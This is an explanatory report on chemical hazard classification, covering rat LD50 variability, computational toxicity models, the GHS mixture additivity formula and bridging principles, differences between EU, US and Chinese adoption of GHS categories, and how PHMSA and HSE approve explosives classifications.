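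Other research makes that explanation plausible. The LD50 of one dioxin is below 0.02 mg/kg in one strain of rat and above 7.2 mg/kg in another. Colchicine, a gout drug, is twice as toxic to female rats as to males of the same strain, while MDMA is more toxic to males. Noise, handling and the time of day also affect rats' physiology, but nobody has measured well how much they change the LD50. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (2026) adds that studies may disagree because their groups differ in size and statistical power, a particular concern for tests with fewer than ten animals.

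### A result of 280 mg/kg

Karmaus and colleagues estimated a margin of uncertainty of ±0.24 on the log10 scale for a single LD50. Since 10^0.24 is about 1.74, dividing and multiplying the measured value by 1.74 gives a plausible range.

For a measured LD50 of 280 mg/kg, the range is 161 to 487 mg/kg. The measured value puts the substance in Category 3 and packing group III, with a skull and crossbones on the label. If a second laboratory got 400 mg/kg, which is well within the range, the substance would be in Category 4, with an exclamation mark on the label and no toxic class for transport. If repeat results scatter symmetrically around 280 mg/kg on a logarithmic scale, a little over 40% of them would be above 300 mg/kg.

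The problem also affects values further from a limit. The whole range stays within Category 3 only if the measured LD50 is between 87 and 173 mg/kg, an interval that covers less than 40% of the category's width on the logarithmic scale.

Under EU law, the classifier uses the LD50 where one is available, without correcting for uncertainty, even when the result is close to a category limit. Results of 280 and 320 mg/kg are almost the same evidence, but a substance with an LD50 of 320 mg/kg can travel without any toxic label. A stricter rule could use the lower end of the uncertainty range, but it would also put many correctly classified substances into a more severe category. For a result slightly above 300 mg/kg, it would be more practical to look for other evidence, such as poisoning cases or data on similar chemicals, before treating the substance as non-toxic in transport.

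### From rats to people

Even a perfectly repeatable rat test might not predict how toxic a substance is to people. Methanol's LD50 in rats, for example, is above 5,000 mg/kg, which would leave it unclassified, but people have died after swallowing between about 300 and 1,000 mg/kg. Humans break methanol down into formic acid and clear the acid much more slowly than rats do. The EU puts methanol in Category 3 because of the human evidence.

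OSHA's rule generally gives reliable human data precedence over other evidence. But a lack of reported poisonings does not override a positive animal result, because few people may have been exposed. If scientists show that a substance harms rats through a mechanism that does not exist in people, however, the classifier should not classify it for that effect.

Good data on human toxicity are rare because human data come mainly from accidents and suicides, where the dose is often unknown. For most chemicals, the rat result therefore determines the category. That result is more reliable for separating very toxic substances from nearly harmless ones than for estimating a lethal human dose.

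### Predictions without animals

Computer models can estimate a chemical's LD50 from its structure by comparing it with chemicals that laboratories have already tested. The best-known effort is CATMoS, the Collaborative Acute Toxicity Modeling Suite. *Free and open-source QSAR-ready workflow for automated standardization of chemical structures* describes how its organisers collected rat data on 11,992 chemicals and shared them with 35 research groups. The groups submitted 139 models, which the organisers tested partly on 3,000 chemicals whose results they had held back. Some models predicted the LD50, and others predicted a category or whether the LD50 was below 50 or above 2,000 mg/kg.

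CATMoS combines the predictions into a consensus. *SAR and QSAR modeling of a large collection of LD50 rat acute*, from the same international project, also found that combined models performed better than single ones. According to *Workflow for predictive risk assessments of UVCBs*, the consensus predicts LD50 values about as well as one rat study predicts another. Its balanced accuracy for the four US pesticide categories is 0.8.

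The model's balanced accuracy of 0.8 and the rat test's 60% agreement measure different things, so the higher figure does not show that the model is more reliable. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to finding the chemicals that belong in a category and excluding those that do not, so guessing would score about 0.5. The 60% is the share of results in exactly the same category. The model was also trained on rat data, so it reproduces errors in that data and would probably be wrong about a substance like methanol in the same way as the rat test.

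The workflow paper applied the model to metal naphthenates, which are complex mixtures of related compounds. It predicted an LD50 between 2,000 and 9,011 mg/kg for every structure in the set. The only available comparison was a rat test of naphthenic acids as a whole, which gave 3,000 mg/kg. This result falls within the predicted range, but it is weak confirmation because the range is wide and there was only one test. The case still shows that such models can sensibly be used to identify substances with an LD50 so far above 2,000 mg/kg that an animal test would add little. A prediction of 280 mg/kg would leave the classifier as uncertain as a rat study would.

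Regulators accept non-animal evidence to different degrees:

- OSHA does not require companies to test chemicals at all. Its criteria do not specify a method, and a classifier may use any scientifically validated one, including tests on cells.
- EU chemicals law allows a model's prediction to replace a test if the model is valid, covers that type of substance and gives a result adequate for classification. The company must also document the method.
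- EPA's *TSCA acute oral toxicity*, the American test rule for industrial chemicals, accepts the three newer OECD methods in place of the classical test and generally supports using as few animals as possible.

The OECD's three guidelines for acute oral toxicity still require live animals, although it publishes non-animal methods for some other hazards and issued guidelines for laboratory assays of skin allergy in July 2026. Death from a swallowed poison is harder to reproduce in a dish because it depends on how the gut absorbs the substance, how the liver changes it and which organs fail. Cell tests have a smaller role for now. ICCVAM evaluated them as a way to choose the starting dose, which can reduce the number of rats needed.

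## Classifying mixtures without testing them

Most products on sale are mixtures, such as paints, cleaners and pesticides, and their makers often change the recipes. Producing animal data for every formulation is practically impossible, even setting ethics aside, according to *Relevance of kinetic interactions and co-formulants for plant protection product liver toxicity*, a study of pesticides. The GHS therefore lets a classifier work out a mixture's acute toxicity from similar products or from its ingredients.

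### The order of steps

OSHA's *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*, the American version of these rules, gives the order:

1. If test data exist for the complete mixture, the classifier uses them.
2. If not, the classifier looks for similar mixtures with test data and applies one of six bridging principles.
3. If there is too little information for bridging, the classifier estimates the hazard from the ingredients.

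The order is different for cancer, genetic mutations and reproductive harm. For these hazards, the classifier starts with the ingredients and uses data on the whole mixture only if there is a specific justification. This is probably because an animal test of a mixture containing a small amount of a carcinogen could easily miss the effect.

The third step also varies with the hazard. For skin damage, the classifier adds up the concentrations of the corrosive ingredients. A mixture is corrosive if the total is at least 5%, and an irritant if it is at least 1% but less than 5%. Strong acids and bases can burn skin at lower concentrations, so for them the classifier uses the pH of the mixture instead. Acute toxicity has its own formula, explained below.

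### Six bridging principles

Each principle extends the category of a tested mixture to an untested one.

| Principle | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | A tested pesticide keeps its category after the maker adds water | The diluent must be no more toxic than the least toxic original ingredient, and must not change the toxicity of the others |
| Batching | A new batch of a tested paint keeps the paint's category | The same manufacturer must make or control both batches, and a significant variation requires a new classification |
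| Concentration | A Category 1 rat poison stays in Category 1 if the maker adds more of its Category 1 ingredient | This works only for Category 1, because a stronger Category 2 mixture might belong in Category 1 |
| Interpolation | Mixtures with 10% and 30% of the same poison are both in Category 3, so one with 20% is too | All three must have identical ingredients, and the first two must have test results |
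| Similar mixtures | A cleaner keeps its category after the maker replaces one solvent with the same amount of another | The solvents must be in the same category, and neither may affect the toxicity of the rest |
| Aerosols | A tested liquid insecticide keeps its category in a spray can | The propellant must not affect the toxicity during spraying |

Suppose a tested concentrate has an LD50 of 200 mg/kg, which is Category 3, and the maker mixes it with an equal weight of water. The classifier may leave the mixture in Category 3 or calculate a new LD50. A supplier who wants the milder label will calculate it, because the result is 400 mg/kg, which is Category 4.

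### The additivity formula

The formula for acute toxicity is:

100/ATEmix = sum of (Ci/ATEi)

Ci is the percentage of each ingredient, and ATEi is its acute toxicity estimate, which is the LD50 if there is one. The formula assumes that half a lethal dose of one ingredient and half a lethal dose of another add up to one lethal dose.

Ingredients normally count if they make up at least 1% of the mixture. The classifier leaves out water, sugar and other ingredients presumed harmless, as well as any that showed no acute toxicity in a limit test at 2,000 mg/kg. An ingredient below 1% still counts if there is reason to think it affects the mixture's classification, which is most likely for ingredients in Categories 1 and 2. For example, 0.5% of a substance with an LD50 of 1 mg/kg gives the whole mixture an estimate of 200 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 3.

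Sometimes the classifier knows only an ingredient's category, perhaps from a supplier's safety data sheet. The rules then provide a converted value:

| Ingredient's category | Value for swallowing (mg/kg) | Value for skin contact (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 500 | 1,100 |

The EU uses the same values, and REACHOnline's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* notes that they do not represent test results. Most are towards the severe end of their category. For example, Category 4 for swallowing covers 300 to 2,000 mg/kg, but its converted value is 500 mg/kg.

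Suppose a mixture is 25% a Category 3 ingredient, 30% a Category 4 ingredient, and 45% water. With the converted values, the sum is 25/100 + 30/500 = 0.31. Dividing 100 by 0.31 gives about 323 mg/kg, so the mixture is just inside Category 4.

### Ingredients of unknown toxicity

Now suppose 15% of the mixture is an ingredient of unknown toxicity, which replaces some of the water. If unknown ingredients made up 10% or less, the classifier would use the ordinary formula, which in effect counts them as harmless. Above 10%, the classifier subtracts their percentage from the 100 in the formula. The result here is (100 − 15)/0.31, or about 274 mg/kg, which moves the mixture to Category 3.

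The missing data make the classification more severe because the correction spreads the known toxicity over 85% of the mixture instead of all of it. This in effect assumes that the unknown ingredient is as toxic as the average of the rest of the mixture. That is more cautious than treating it as non-toxic, but it is not the worst case. If the ingredient had an LD50 of 5 mg/kg, the mixture's estimate would be about 30 mg/kg, which is Category 2.

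The estimate changes abruptly at the 10% limit. It is 323 mg/kg when the mixture contains 10% of the unknown ingredient, but drops to 287 mg/kg at 11%, which puts a skull and crossbones on the label. The supplier can avoid the more severe category by slightly reducing the amount of the ingredient. It can also test the ingredient, and if a limit test shows no toxicity, the estimate returns to 323 mg/kg.

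The label and safety data sheet must state that 15% of the mixture consists of an ingredient of unknown acute oral toxicity. This requirement starts at 1%, so it also covers mixtures that do not need the corrected formula. This is useful because the calculation for those mixtures ignores the unknown ingredient.

### Replacing an assumed value with a measured one

The 100 mg/kg used for the first ingredient was only a stand-in for Category 3. If a test has given an LD50 of 290 mg/kg, the classifier must use that figure instead, even though the ingredient is still in Category 3.

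| First ingredient | No unknown ingredients | 15% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Converted value, 100 mg/kg | 323 mg/kg, Category 4 | 274 mg/kg, Category 3 |
| Measured value, 290 mg/kg | 684 mg/kg, Category 4 | 581 mg/kg, Category 4 |

The measured value more than doubles the estimate and moves the second mixture out of Category 3, although the mixture has not changed. The milder category is fairly secure. A single rat study has a margin of error of a factor of 1.74, and if the ingredient's true LD50 were lower by that much, the estimate with 15% unknown would be about 405 mg/kg, still outside Category 3.

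Better data can also make the category more severe. With a measured LD50 of 60 mg/kg for the first ingredient, the mixture without unknowns would have an estimate of 210 mg/kg and belong in Category 3. A supplier that has only the converted value and suspects the ingredient is at the toxic end of its category therefore has some reason not to look for a measured value.

### Calculated against tested categories

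Several groups have compared the formula's results with animal tests of the same products. *Performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation for Predicting Acute Oral Toxicity* (Hamm, Allen and colleagues, 2021) covered 620 agrochemical products and 51 antimicrobial cleaners from eight companies. *Assessment of Acute Oral Toxicity for Mixtures Using In Silico Modeling Methods* (Chushak, Gearhart and Linakis, 2021), done for the US Air Force, covered 503 mixtures. The researchers had ingredient data for only about half of the mixtures they considered, so they filled the gaps with predictions from CATMoS, the computer model trained on rat results.

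Le, Cheng and colleagues at California's pesticide regulator examined 51 spray adjuvants (products that help pesticides spread or work better) in *A study evaluating performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation*. They could calculate a result for only 34 because many ingredients had no LD50. The German institute BfR's pilot study, described in Coja's *Application of the calculation method in regulatory risk assessment*, included only products that an animal test had put in a toxic category.

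| Sample | Same category | Calculation too mild | Calculation too severe | Too mild, among products the animal test classified as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671 pesticides and cleaners | 72% | 18% | 10% | 42% of 290 |
| 503 mixtures (Air Force) | 72% | 11% | 17% | 32% of 173 |
| 34 spray adjuvants | 82% | 3% | 15% | 1 of 1 |
| BfR pilot | – | – | – | 42% |

The overall agreement makes the formula look better than it is, because most of the products had low toxicity. Animal tests put only one of the 34 adjuvants in the Californian sample in a toxic category, and the formula missed it. Calling them all non-toxic would have been right 97% of the time. In the largest sample, calling every product non-toxic would have been right 57% of the time, so the formula's 72% is a real but modest improvement.

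The last column of the table is more informative. Among products that the animal test classified as toxic, the formula gave too mild a category in roughly a third to two fifths of cases in the three larger samples. Kurth, Wend and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative assessment of the CLP calculation method and in vivo testing*, found a similar figure for pesticides, about 45% for both swallowing and inhalation. The formula did worst on the 50 Category 3 products in the largest sample, putting only 10 in the right category and leaving another 10 out of the toxic categories altogether.

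Hamm and colleagues point out that a repeated animal test could also give a milder category. That explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. In Karmaus and colleagues' data on single chemicals, repeat results for Category 3 were milder 31% of the time, compared with 72% for the formula here. Hamm and colleagues also counted a test result of 300 to 2,000 mg/kg as 300, which could make a product look more toxic than it was and may have exaggerated the errors. They caution that their sample contained too few highly toxic products to draw firm conclusions about them.

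Some disagreements between the calculation and the animal test come from products near a category limit. One pesticide in the BfR study was more than two thirds Category 4 ingredients. The calculation gave 2,103 mg/kg, just outside that category, but the animal test put the product inside it. The uncertainty in the ingredients' LD50 values is easily large enough to explain the difference.

The errors also depend on the choice of input data. Chushak and colleagues classified 272 mixtures using first the median LD50 for each active ingredient and then the lowest. Using the lowest values reduced the number of mixtures in too mild a category from 46 to 28, but increased the number in too severe a category from 20 to 50. A regulator that wanted to miss fewer toxic products could therefore require the lowest reported LD50, but this would lead to more unnecessary warnings.

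Corvaro, Gehen and colleagues analysed 225 agrochemical formulations in *GHS additivity formula* (2016) and called the formula "a true replacement method" for animal tests. Later evidence supports this for products of low toxicity but not for toxic ones. A calculated value of 10,000 mg/kg is usually a good reason not to run an animal test, while a calculated value of 400 mg/kg calls for other evidence, such as data on a similar product.

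European pesticide reviews already accept calculated results. According to *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance 8‐methyldecan‐2‐yl*, the product Lithos CornProtect had no acute toxicity studies, and its classification was calculated from its ingredients. *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance maltodextrin* describes the same approach for the product Eradicoat, although toxicological data were missing for some of its components. In the United States, the EPA set up a pilot programme in which companies submit calculated values together with animal studies so that the agency can compare them.

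### When additivity fails

The formula can be badly wrong when one ingredient, such as the liquid that carries a substance, changes how the body absorbs or removes another. In one set of rat studies presented by Coja, the same substance had an LD50 of 31 mg/kg in peanut oil, 87 in corn oil and more than 5,000 as a suspension in 1% methylcellulose, a thickener. Those results range from Category 2 to no category. The bridging principle for similar mixtures therefore needs care when the solvents differ, because the same poison can be much more dangerous in one harmless solvent than in another.

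Pesticides often contain surfactants, which help their ingredients mix and spread. In *Effects of co-formulants on the absorption and secretion of active substances*, Karaca, Fischer and colleagues (2021) placed the insecticide abamectin on one side of a layer of human intestinal cells. After eight hours, about 24% had passed through. When the researchers added surfactants in the same proportions as in a commercial product, the figure rose to 32%, while the flow in the opposite direction fell from 21% to 14%. The surfactants loosened the cell membranes, and most also inhibited a protein that pumps foreign substances out of cells.

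More surfactant did not always increase absorption. At much higher concentrations, only 19% of the abamectin passed through, possibly because the surfactants had enclosed it in tiny clusters. Abamectin with its surfactants was more toxic to the cells than addition predicted, but the complete commercial product was less toxic. A herbicide product in the same study was more toxic than predicted, so no single correction factor could fix the errors in both directions.

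These were tests on cells, so they do not show how much an LD50 in rats would change. *Comparative toxicity of plant protection products, their active substances and mixtures* found that complete products were more toxic to liver cells and zebrafish embryos than their active substances alone. The rat data could not confirm this, because two of the three products had an LD50 above the highest dose tested.

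One BfR case suggests that the errors can be very large in animals too. Every main ingredient had an LD50 above 2,000 mg/kg, and the formula gave 60,000 mg/kg for the product. The animal test put the product in Category 3, at 300 mg/kg or less, so the calculated value was at least 200 times too high. An interaction between ingredients might explain this, but BfR's presenter concluded that some of the ingredient data were unreliable.

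Karaca and colleagues cite reviews that found such strong interactions to be generally rare. OSHA requires classifiers to consider any available information that ingredients strengthen each other's effects. Classifiers need sufficient data to choose a milder category on the grounds that ingredients weaken each other's effects. However, OSHA does not require testing for interactions, so if nobody has studied a combination, the classifier adds up the ingredients.

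## How the EU, the United States and China adopt the GHS categories

The EU, the United States and China all follow the GHS, which lets each country choose which parts to adopt. For example, Chinese standards require a warning about swallowing a substance with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg, but EU law and American workplace rules do not.

### The building block rule

Every hazard class in the GHS is a "building block" that a country may adopt or leave out, and so is every category within a class. The United Nations asks countries to respect three conditions:

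- They should not change the limits of a category they adopt. A country that uses Category 3 for swallowing should not move its upper limit from 300 to 500 mg/kg.
- If they adopt a category, they should also adopt every more severe one. A country may stop at Category 4, but it should not use Categories 1, 2 and 4 without Category 3.
- They may merge sub-categories, such as 1A and 1B for carcinogens, but should not merge whole categories if the rest would then need new numbers.

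These conditions keep the categories comparable. A buyer who sees Category 3 on a foreign data sheet knows what range of LD50 it covers, even if the buyer's own country uses a different number of categories. A country can also choose different blocks for different settings, since consumers may not need to know about some physical hazards that matter in a factory.

The GHS also sometimes offers a choice of concentration limits, which can matter more than a missing category. For a mixture containing a substance suspected of harming fertility or unborn children, OSHA uses a limit of 0.1% and the EU uses 3%. A cleaning product with 1% of such a substance is therefore classified as a reproductive hazard in an American workplace but not in the EU, and both classifications are consistent with the GHS.

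Adoption has taken much longer than governments planned. A world summit in 2002 called for the GHS to be fully operational by 2008, and the current international target is 2030. Adoption was easier in transport because a few codes cover most of the world, whereas in other sectors each country has to amend many separate laws.

### Three sets of choices

| | EU (CLP Regulation) | United States (OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard) | China (GB 30000 series) |
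|---|---|---|---|
| GHS edition | Sixth and seventh, through a 2019 amendment | Seventh, with parts of the eighth | Eighth for the 2024 general rules, fourth for the 2013 standard on acute toxicity |
| Acute toxicity categories | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Examples of what it leaves out | Category 4 flammable liquids | Environmental hazards | No class in the edition it follows |
| What it adds | Endocrine disruption and persistent chemicals | Combustible dust, simple asphyxiants and hazards not otherwise classified | Nothing comparable |
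| Who classifies | The supplier, unless the substance is on the binding list | The manufacturer or importer | The manufacturer or importer, using an official list where it applies |
| Official list | Binding, with more than 4,000 entries | None | A catalogue with 2,828 entries in its 2015 edition |

OSHA has no environmental classes because its authority covers only workplaces. The EU omits Category 4 flammable liquids, which have a flash point above 60°C and up to 93°C. Little Pro (2016) gives this omission as an example of the building block approach. A solvent with a flash point of 80°C is a "combustible liquid" in the United States and China but has no flammability class in the EU.

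Classification also depends on which edition of the GHS a country adopts. OSHA's rule still takes its explosive categories from the transport divisions, which the GHS stopped doing in its ninth edition. Many other countries are at a similar stage. According to the United Nations, Australia completed its move to the seventh edition in January 2023, and Canada's transition period ended in December 2025.

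China is using two editions of the GHS at once. Its new general standard, GB 30000.1-2024, took effect on 1 August 2025 and follows the eighth edition, but its 2013 standard on acute toxicity follows the fourth. This makes little difference for acute toxicity, because the limits are the same in both editions, but it matters more for classes that the fourth edition did not have, such as desensitized explosives.

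The three systems also give companies different amounts of freedom. EU authorities use the binding list mainly for pesticides and severe long-term effects such as cancer. A supplier must use the listed classification and assess any hazards the entry does not cover. Some companies have challenged entries in court. For acute toxicity, many older entries give only a minimum category, and a supplier with evidence of greater toxicity must choose a more severe one.

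An American manufacturer has no such list to follow, so it classifies its own chemicals, and OSHA may question the classification during an inspection. China uses its catalogue both to classify chemicals and to help decide which ones need licences. The catalogue's criteria for acute toxicity cover only Categories 1 to 3.

### The labels for 400 and 3,000 mg/kg

Suppose a company sells two substances whose only hazard is oral toxicity, one with an LD50 of 400 mg/kg and the other with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg. The table below has two rows for the United States because the EPA regulates pesticide labels separately.

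| System | 400 mg/kg | 3,000 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Category 4: exclamation mark, "Warning", "Harmful if swallowed" | No acute toxicity label |
| United States, workplace | Category 4: exclamation mark, "Warning", "Harmful if swallowed" | No acute toxicity label |
| United States, pesticide | EPA Category II: "Warning", "May be fatal if swallowed" | EPA Category III: "Caution", "Harmful if swallowed" |
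| China | Category 4: exclamation mark, "Warning", "Harmful if swallowed" (in Chinese) | Category 5: no symbol, "Warning", "May be harmful if swallowed" (in Chinese) |

The three GHS-based systems classify the first substance the same way because China uses the same limits for Categories 1 to 4 as the EU and OSHA. They differ on the second only because China adopted Category 5.

There are good reasons to leave Category 5 out. A commonly cited LD50 for table salt in rats is about 3,000 mg/kg, so requiring warnings on Category 5 substances would mean requiring them on salt. Frequent warnings about minor hazards may make people less attentive to serious ones. Category 5 can also create a reason for more animal testing. If rats survive a limit test at 2,000 mg/kg, the substance can be left unclassified in the EU, but the result does not show whether it belongs in Category 5.

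American pesticide labels differ because the EPA has not adopted the GHS for them. The EPA's categories end at 50, 500 and 5,000 mg/kg, and its wording is stronger for the same test result. "Harmful if swallowed" means an LD50 of 300 to 2,000 mg/kg on a workplace label but 500 to 5,000 mg/kg on a pesticide label. A pesticide's safety data sheet follows OSHA's criteria, so a farm worker could read "May be fatal if swallowed" on the container and "Harmful if swallowed" on the sheet for the same product. The building block conditions would prevent this kind of confusion if the EPA applied them.

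### The American update

In May 2024 OSHA moved its rule from the third edition of the GHS to the seventh. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026), a notice published on 15 January 2026, then postponed every remaining deadline by four months:

| | Suppliers must reclassify and relabel by | Employers must update workplace labels and training by |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | 19 May 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
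| Mixtures | 19 November 2027 | 19 May 2028 |

OSHA still had not finished its guidance days before the first deadline. It published a classification guide the same month (Bergeson, 2026, *Revised HCS November 20, 2026, Deadline for Employers Is Fast Approaching*). Before each deadline, companies may follow the 2012 version of the rule, the new version or both. Until November 2027, two suppliers can therefore legally sell the same mixture with different labels.

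Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 4 million current American safety data sheets, 50.7% of which had not been revised since the new rule took effect. In workplace collections, only about one sheet in five was a version from after the rule.

The first figure does not mean that half of the suppliers are breaking the law, because the deadline for mixtures is a year away and some chemicals have the same classification under both versions. The data also come from SDS Manager, which sells software for managing data sheets. The gap between the two figures is more worrying, because it suggests that workplaces often keep an old sheet after the supplier has issued a new one.

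### The EU's additional classes

In 2023 the EU added several hazard classes that the GHS does not contain:

- **Endocrine disruption**, with one class for human health and another for the environment. These classes cover substances that alter the hormone system and cause harm as a result.
- **Persistent chemicals that build up in living things.** One class is for those that are also toxic, and another is for those that are very persistent and accumulate very strongly, even without proof of toxicity.
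- **Persistent chemicals that move easily through water**, again with one class for toxic substances and another for extreme cases. These chemicals can spread through groundwater and are difficult to remove from drinking water.

Classifying a substance as an endocrine disruptor requires evidence of hormonal activity, evidence of harm in a whole organism or its offspring, and a biologically plausible link between the two. Category 1 is for known or presumed disruptors, and Category 2 is for suspected ones. No single test value determines the category the way the LD50 does for acute toxicity, so experts may reasonably disagree.

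The mobility classes use Koc, a measure of how strongly a substance binds to the organic carbon in soil. A substance is mobile if the base-10 logarithm of its Koc is below 3, and very mobile if it is below 2. To be classified, it must also break down slowly enough to count as persistent.

The label of a Category 1 endocrine disruptor carries the words "May cause endocrine disruption in humans" and the signal word "Danger". It has no symbol for this hazard because the GHS does not provide one. Suppliers must apply the new classes to substances entering the market from 1 May 2025, and to those already on sale by 1 November 2026. For mixtures, the dates are 1 May 2026 for new ones and 1 May 2028 for those already on sale.

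### Should the EU have waited for the UN?

Before 2023, the EU already identified endocrine disruptors under its laws on pesticides, biocides and industrial chemicals, but each law had its own procedure, and product labels did not necessarily show the result. A common hazard class solves both problems. Waiting for the UN sub-committee to agree on criteria could have taken many years, during which people would have continued to use products without the warning.

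The main objection is that the GHS exists to prevent this kind of difference. A company may now need an additional assessment for the EU market, and its product will carry a hazard warning there but not elsewhere. If other regions add their own classes with their own criteria, a later agreement will be harder to reach because each region will have companies and laws that depend on its version. Other EU laws can also restrict a substance because of its class. The toy safety rules adopted in 2025, for example, restrict endocrine disruptors.

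The building block conditions govern how a country uses the GHS classes, not whether it may add others, so they do not settle the dispute. The United States has also covered some hazards before the GHS did. OSHA's 2012 rule covered pyrophoric gases, which ignite by themselves in air. The GHS added them in 2015, and a year later the United States was the only one of the four systems in Little Pro's comparison to cover them. The EU adopted them afterwards. OSHA's rule also covered simple asphyxiants, gases that suffocate people by displacing oxygen. The 2025 edition of the GHS has no class for that hazard but includes guidance on identifying it.

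These examples suggest that one jurisdiction acting early can lead to an international standard instead of a permanent split. Endocrine disruption will probably be harder to standardize, because the evidence on hormones requires much more interpretation than a test of whether a gas ignites in air.

The eleventh edition of the GHS does not contain the EU's classes. CIRS Group, a chemical regulation consultancy, reports draft changes from July 2026 for the twelfth edition, mainly on physical hazards and advice on skin contact. An international version of the EU classes therefore seems unlikely before the thirteenth edition, which would normally appear in 2029.

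### The EU's delayed label rules

The EU has meanwhile postponed other requirements, which a 2024 revision of CLP introduced on matters such as the size of label text and online sales. It first delayed them until 1 January 2028. On 17 June 2026, negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed to extend the delay to 1 January 2030, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Chimica* reported. Ministers approved the change in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

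The simplified rules also give companies 15 months to introduce new labels, instead of six. Dobler (2026), in *Chemikalien-Omnibus*, estimates the savings at €363 million or more. However, a product could keep an outdated label nine months longer after its classification changes. This delay should not affect the dates for the additional hazard classes, because those classes come from the separate 2023 act.

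### How often countries agree

Even countries that adopt the same categories can classify the same substance differently. According to UNITAR, the UN's training institute, this can happen because the countries have different data, consider different classes and categories, or have experts who interpret the data differently.

Yazid, Ta and Mokhtar (2020) compared official classification lists from the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand. The classifications matched for 54% of the results on cancer, 66% on genetic mutations and 37% on reproductive harm. Classifying these hazards requires a lot of expert judgement, so there is probably less disagreement about hazards with a simple numerical limit. The comparison is also of little use for understanding the United States, which has no official list.

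For acute toxicity, the choice of study probably causes more disagreement than the categories do. In Karmaus and colleagues' data, repeated rat studies of the same chemical gave the same category only about 60% of the time on average. When good results exist for several species, both EU and American rules require the classifier to use scientific judgement in choosing the most appropriate LD50. Two authorities could therefore apply the same limits correctly and still put a substance in different categories. The GHS also allows classification from valid older data without new tests, which avoids killing more animals but leaves conflicting results in use.

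A shared international list could reduce these differences. A working group of the UN sub-committee has surveyed existing lists and received responses from ten national or regional authorities, three UN bodies and three non-governmental organisations. But a shared list would produce uniform labels only if governments made it binding, and some do not make even their own lists binding. Japan publishes its official classifications as a voluntary reference, so a Japanese company may classify a chemical differently if it has other evidence.

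## Approving, disputing and recognising a classification

Chemical suppliers and battery makers mostly classify their own products, but a company with a new explosive usually needs a national authority to approve its classification. Until the authority agrees, the company may move the explosive only under special arrangements, such as those for test samples.

### An application in the United States

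eCFR's *New explosives*, the current text of the US regulation 49 CFR 173.56, treats an explosive as "new" if its producer has not made it before, even if other companies have made it for decades. An explosive also counts as new when its producer changes the formulation, design or process in a way that alters any of the explosive's properties. Including process changes is useful because the UN rules for fertilizers clearly require a new classification only when the composition changes. PHMSA also treats waste contaminated with explosives as a new explosive.

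The application has five steps:

1. The producer tells an approved laboratory the range of each ingredient and the manufacturing tolerances that the approval should cover.
2. The laboratory assigns a tentative class in writing, so that a sample can travel to it by road, rail or sea. The package must carry the words "SAMPLE FOR LABORATORY EXAMINATION".
3. The laboratory examines the explosive and recommends a shipping description, division and compatibility group.
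4. The producer sends the laboratory's report to PHMSA. Under the rule that took effect in July 2026, explosives applications must go through PHMSA's online portal instead of by post, email or fax.
5. PHMSA's scientists evaluate the data. If the application meets the criteria, PHMSA issues a classification letter, which sets out any limitations and assigns an EX number.

The examiner must be resident in the United States, have at least ten years' experience of testing explosives, and neither make or sell explosives nor depend financially on a company that does. PHMSA's *Explosive Test Labs* lists the approved organisations. The independence requirements keep manufacturers from examining their own products, but a laboratory that wants repeat business may still prefer not to disappoint its customers, so PHMSA's own review is important. SAAMI, the ammunition makers' group, asked PHMSA to consider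 relying more fully on the laboratories' recommendations. PHMSA did not make this change in its 2026 rule, but invited SAAMI to petition for it with supporting economic and safety data.

Some products have a shorter route. One common blasting explosive, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, needs only the detonator test from series 5, which the manufacturer may run. For 17 types of ground firework, the portal compares the manufacturer's data with the criteria and issues a certificate automatically. PHMSA expects this to save its staff 846 hours a year and plans to check the submissions through a quality review.

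An automatic comparison can detect a figure over the limit but not a false one. The American Fireworks Standards Laboratory, an industry testing body, told PHMSA that some imported consumer fireworks differ materially from what their approvals describe. It wanted PHMSA to audit every product that needs an approval number. PHMSA said only that it would consider the idea when planning inspections.

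### An application in Great Britain

HSE classifies non-military explosives in Great Britain, while the defence authorities classify military ones. HSE accepts several kinds of case:

- results from the UN tests;
- an analogy with a similar explosive that HSE or the military authority has already classified;
- a technical argument supported by documents;
- a classification from a country outside ADR, the European road agreement, which HSE may recognise;
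- the UN default table, for fireworks made in Britain or in a country without a competent authority.

The applicant fills in the form for its type of product and signs a declaration. HSE does not process unsigned or incomplete forms. For explosives made in Britain, the applicant also needs proof from the Vehicle Certification Agency that the packaging meets ADR requirements.

HSE gives its decision in a Competent Authority Document, which records the UN number, the classification code, a description of the package, the maximum mass of explosive in it and any conditions. HSE does not issue the document until the applicant has paid, and nobody may legally carry the explosive before then. Applicants must also pay for work on applications that end early.

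Most approvals have no time limit, but those for fireworks last ten years. HSE can also grant a temporary approval without full UN test results if the applicant makes a technical case for it, for example when a product has to be transported for research before its testing is finished.

After approval, HSE may take samples at the supplier's premises or anywhere along the distribution chain. If a product does not match its approval, the company may have to correct the problem and pay HSE's costs. In the United States, PHMSA can modify, suspend or terminate an approval, but it must normally let the holder show why it should not do so first.

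HSE also sells explosives tests, but according to its *Explosives and Pyrotechnic Testing*, the testing business operates independently of the staff who classify explosives. Without that separation, HSE would be judging evidence that a customer had paid it to produce.

### How far an authority may depart from the tests

Under the Manual, an authority may omit, change or add tests if doing so gives a more accurate assessment of the hazard. This discretion is necessary because the United Nations could not write a procedure for every product. However, two authorities can use their discretion differently and assign different classes based on similar evidence.

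American law goes further by also letting PHMSA depart from the criteria when experience or other data show that a product is more or less hazardous than they indicate. PHMSA may then specify another class or exempt the product, and it can impose a stricter class even if the product passed its tests.

In Britain, a company that wants to depart from the Manual should get HSE's agreement before the test starts. Otherwise, it might choose its departures afterwards to explain away a bad result. The company may, for example, be able to leave out the aluminium screens in the bonfire test if it is sure that nothing will produce fragments. If it leaves out the instruments that measure heat, HSE may ask for a calculation of the heat flux instead.

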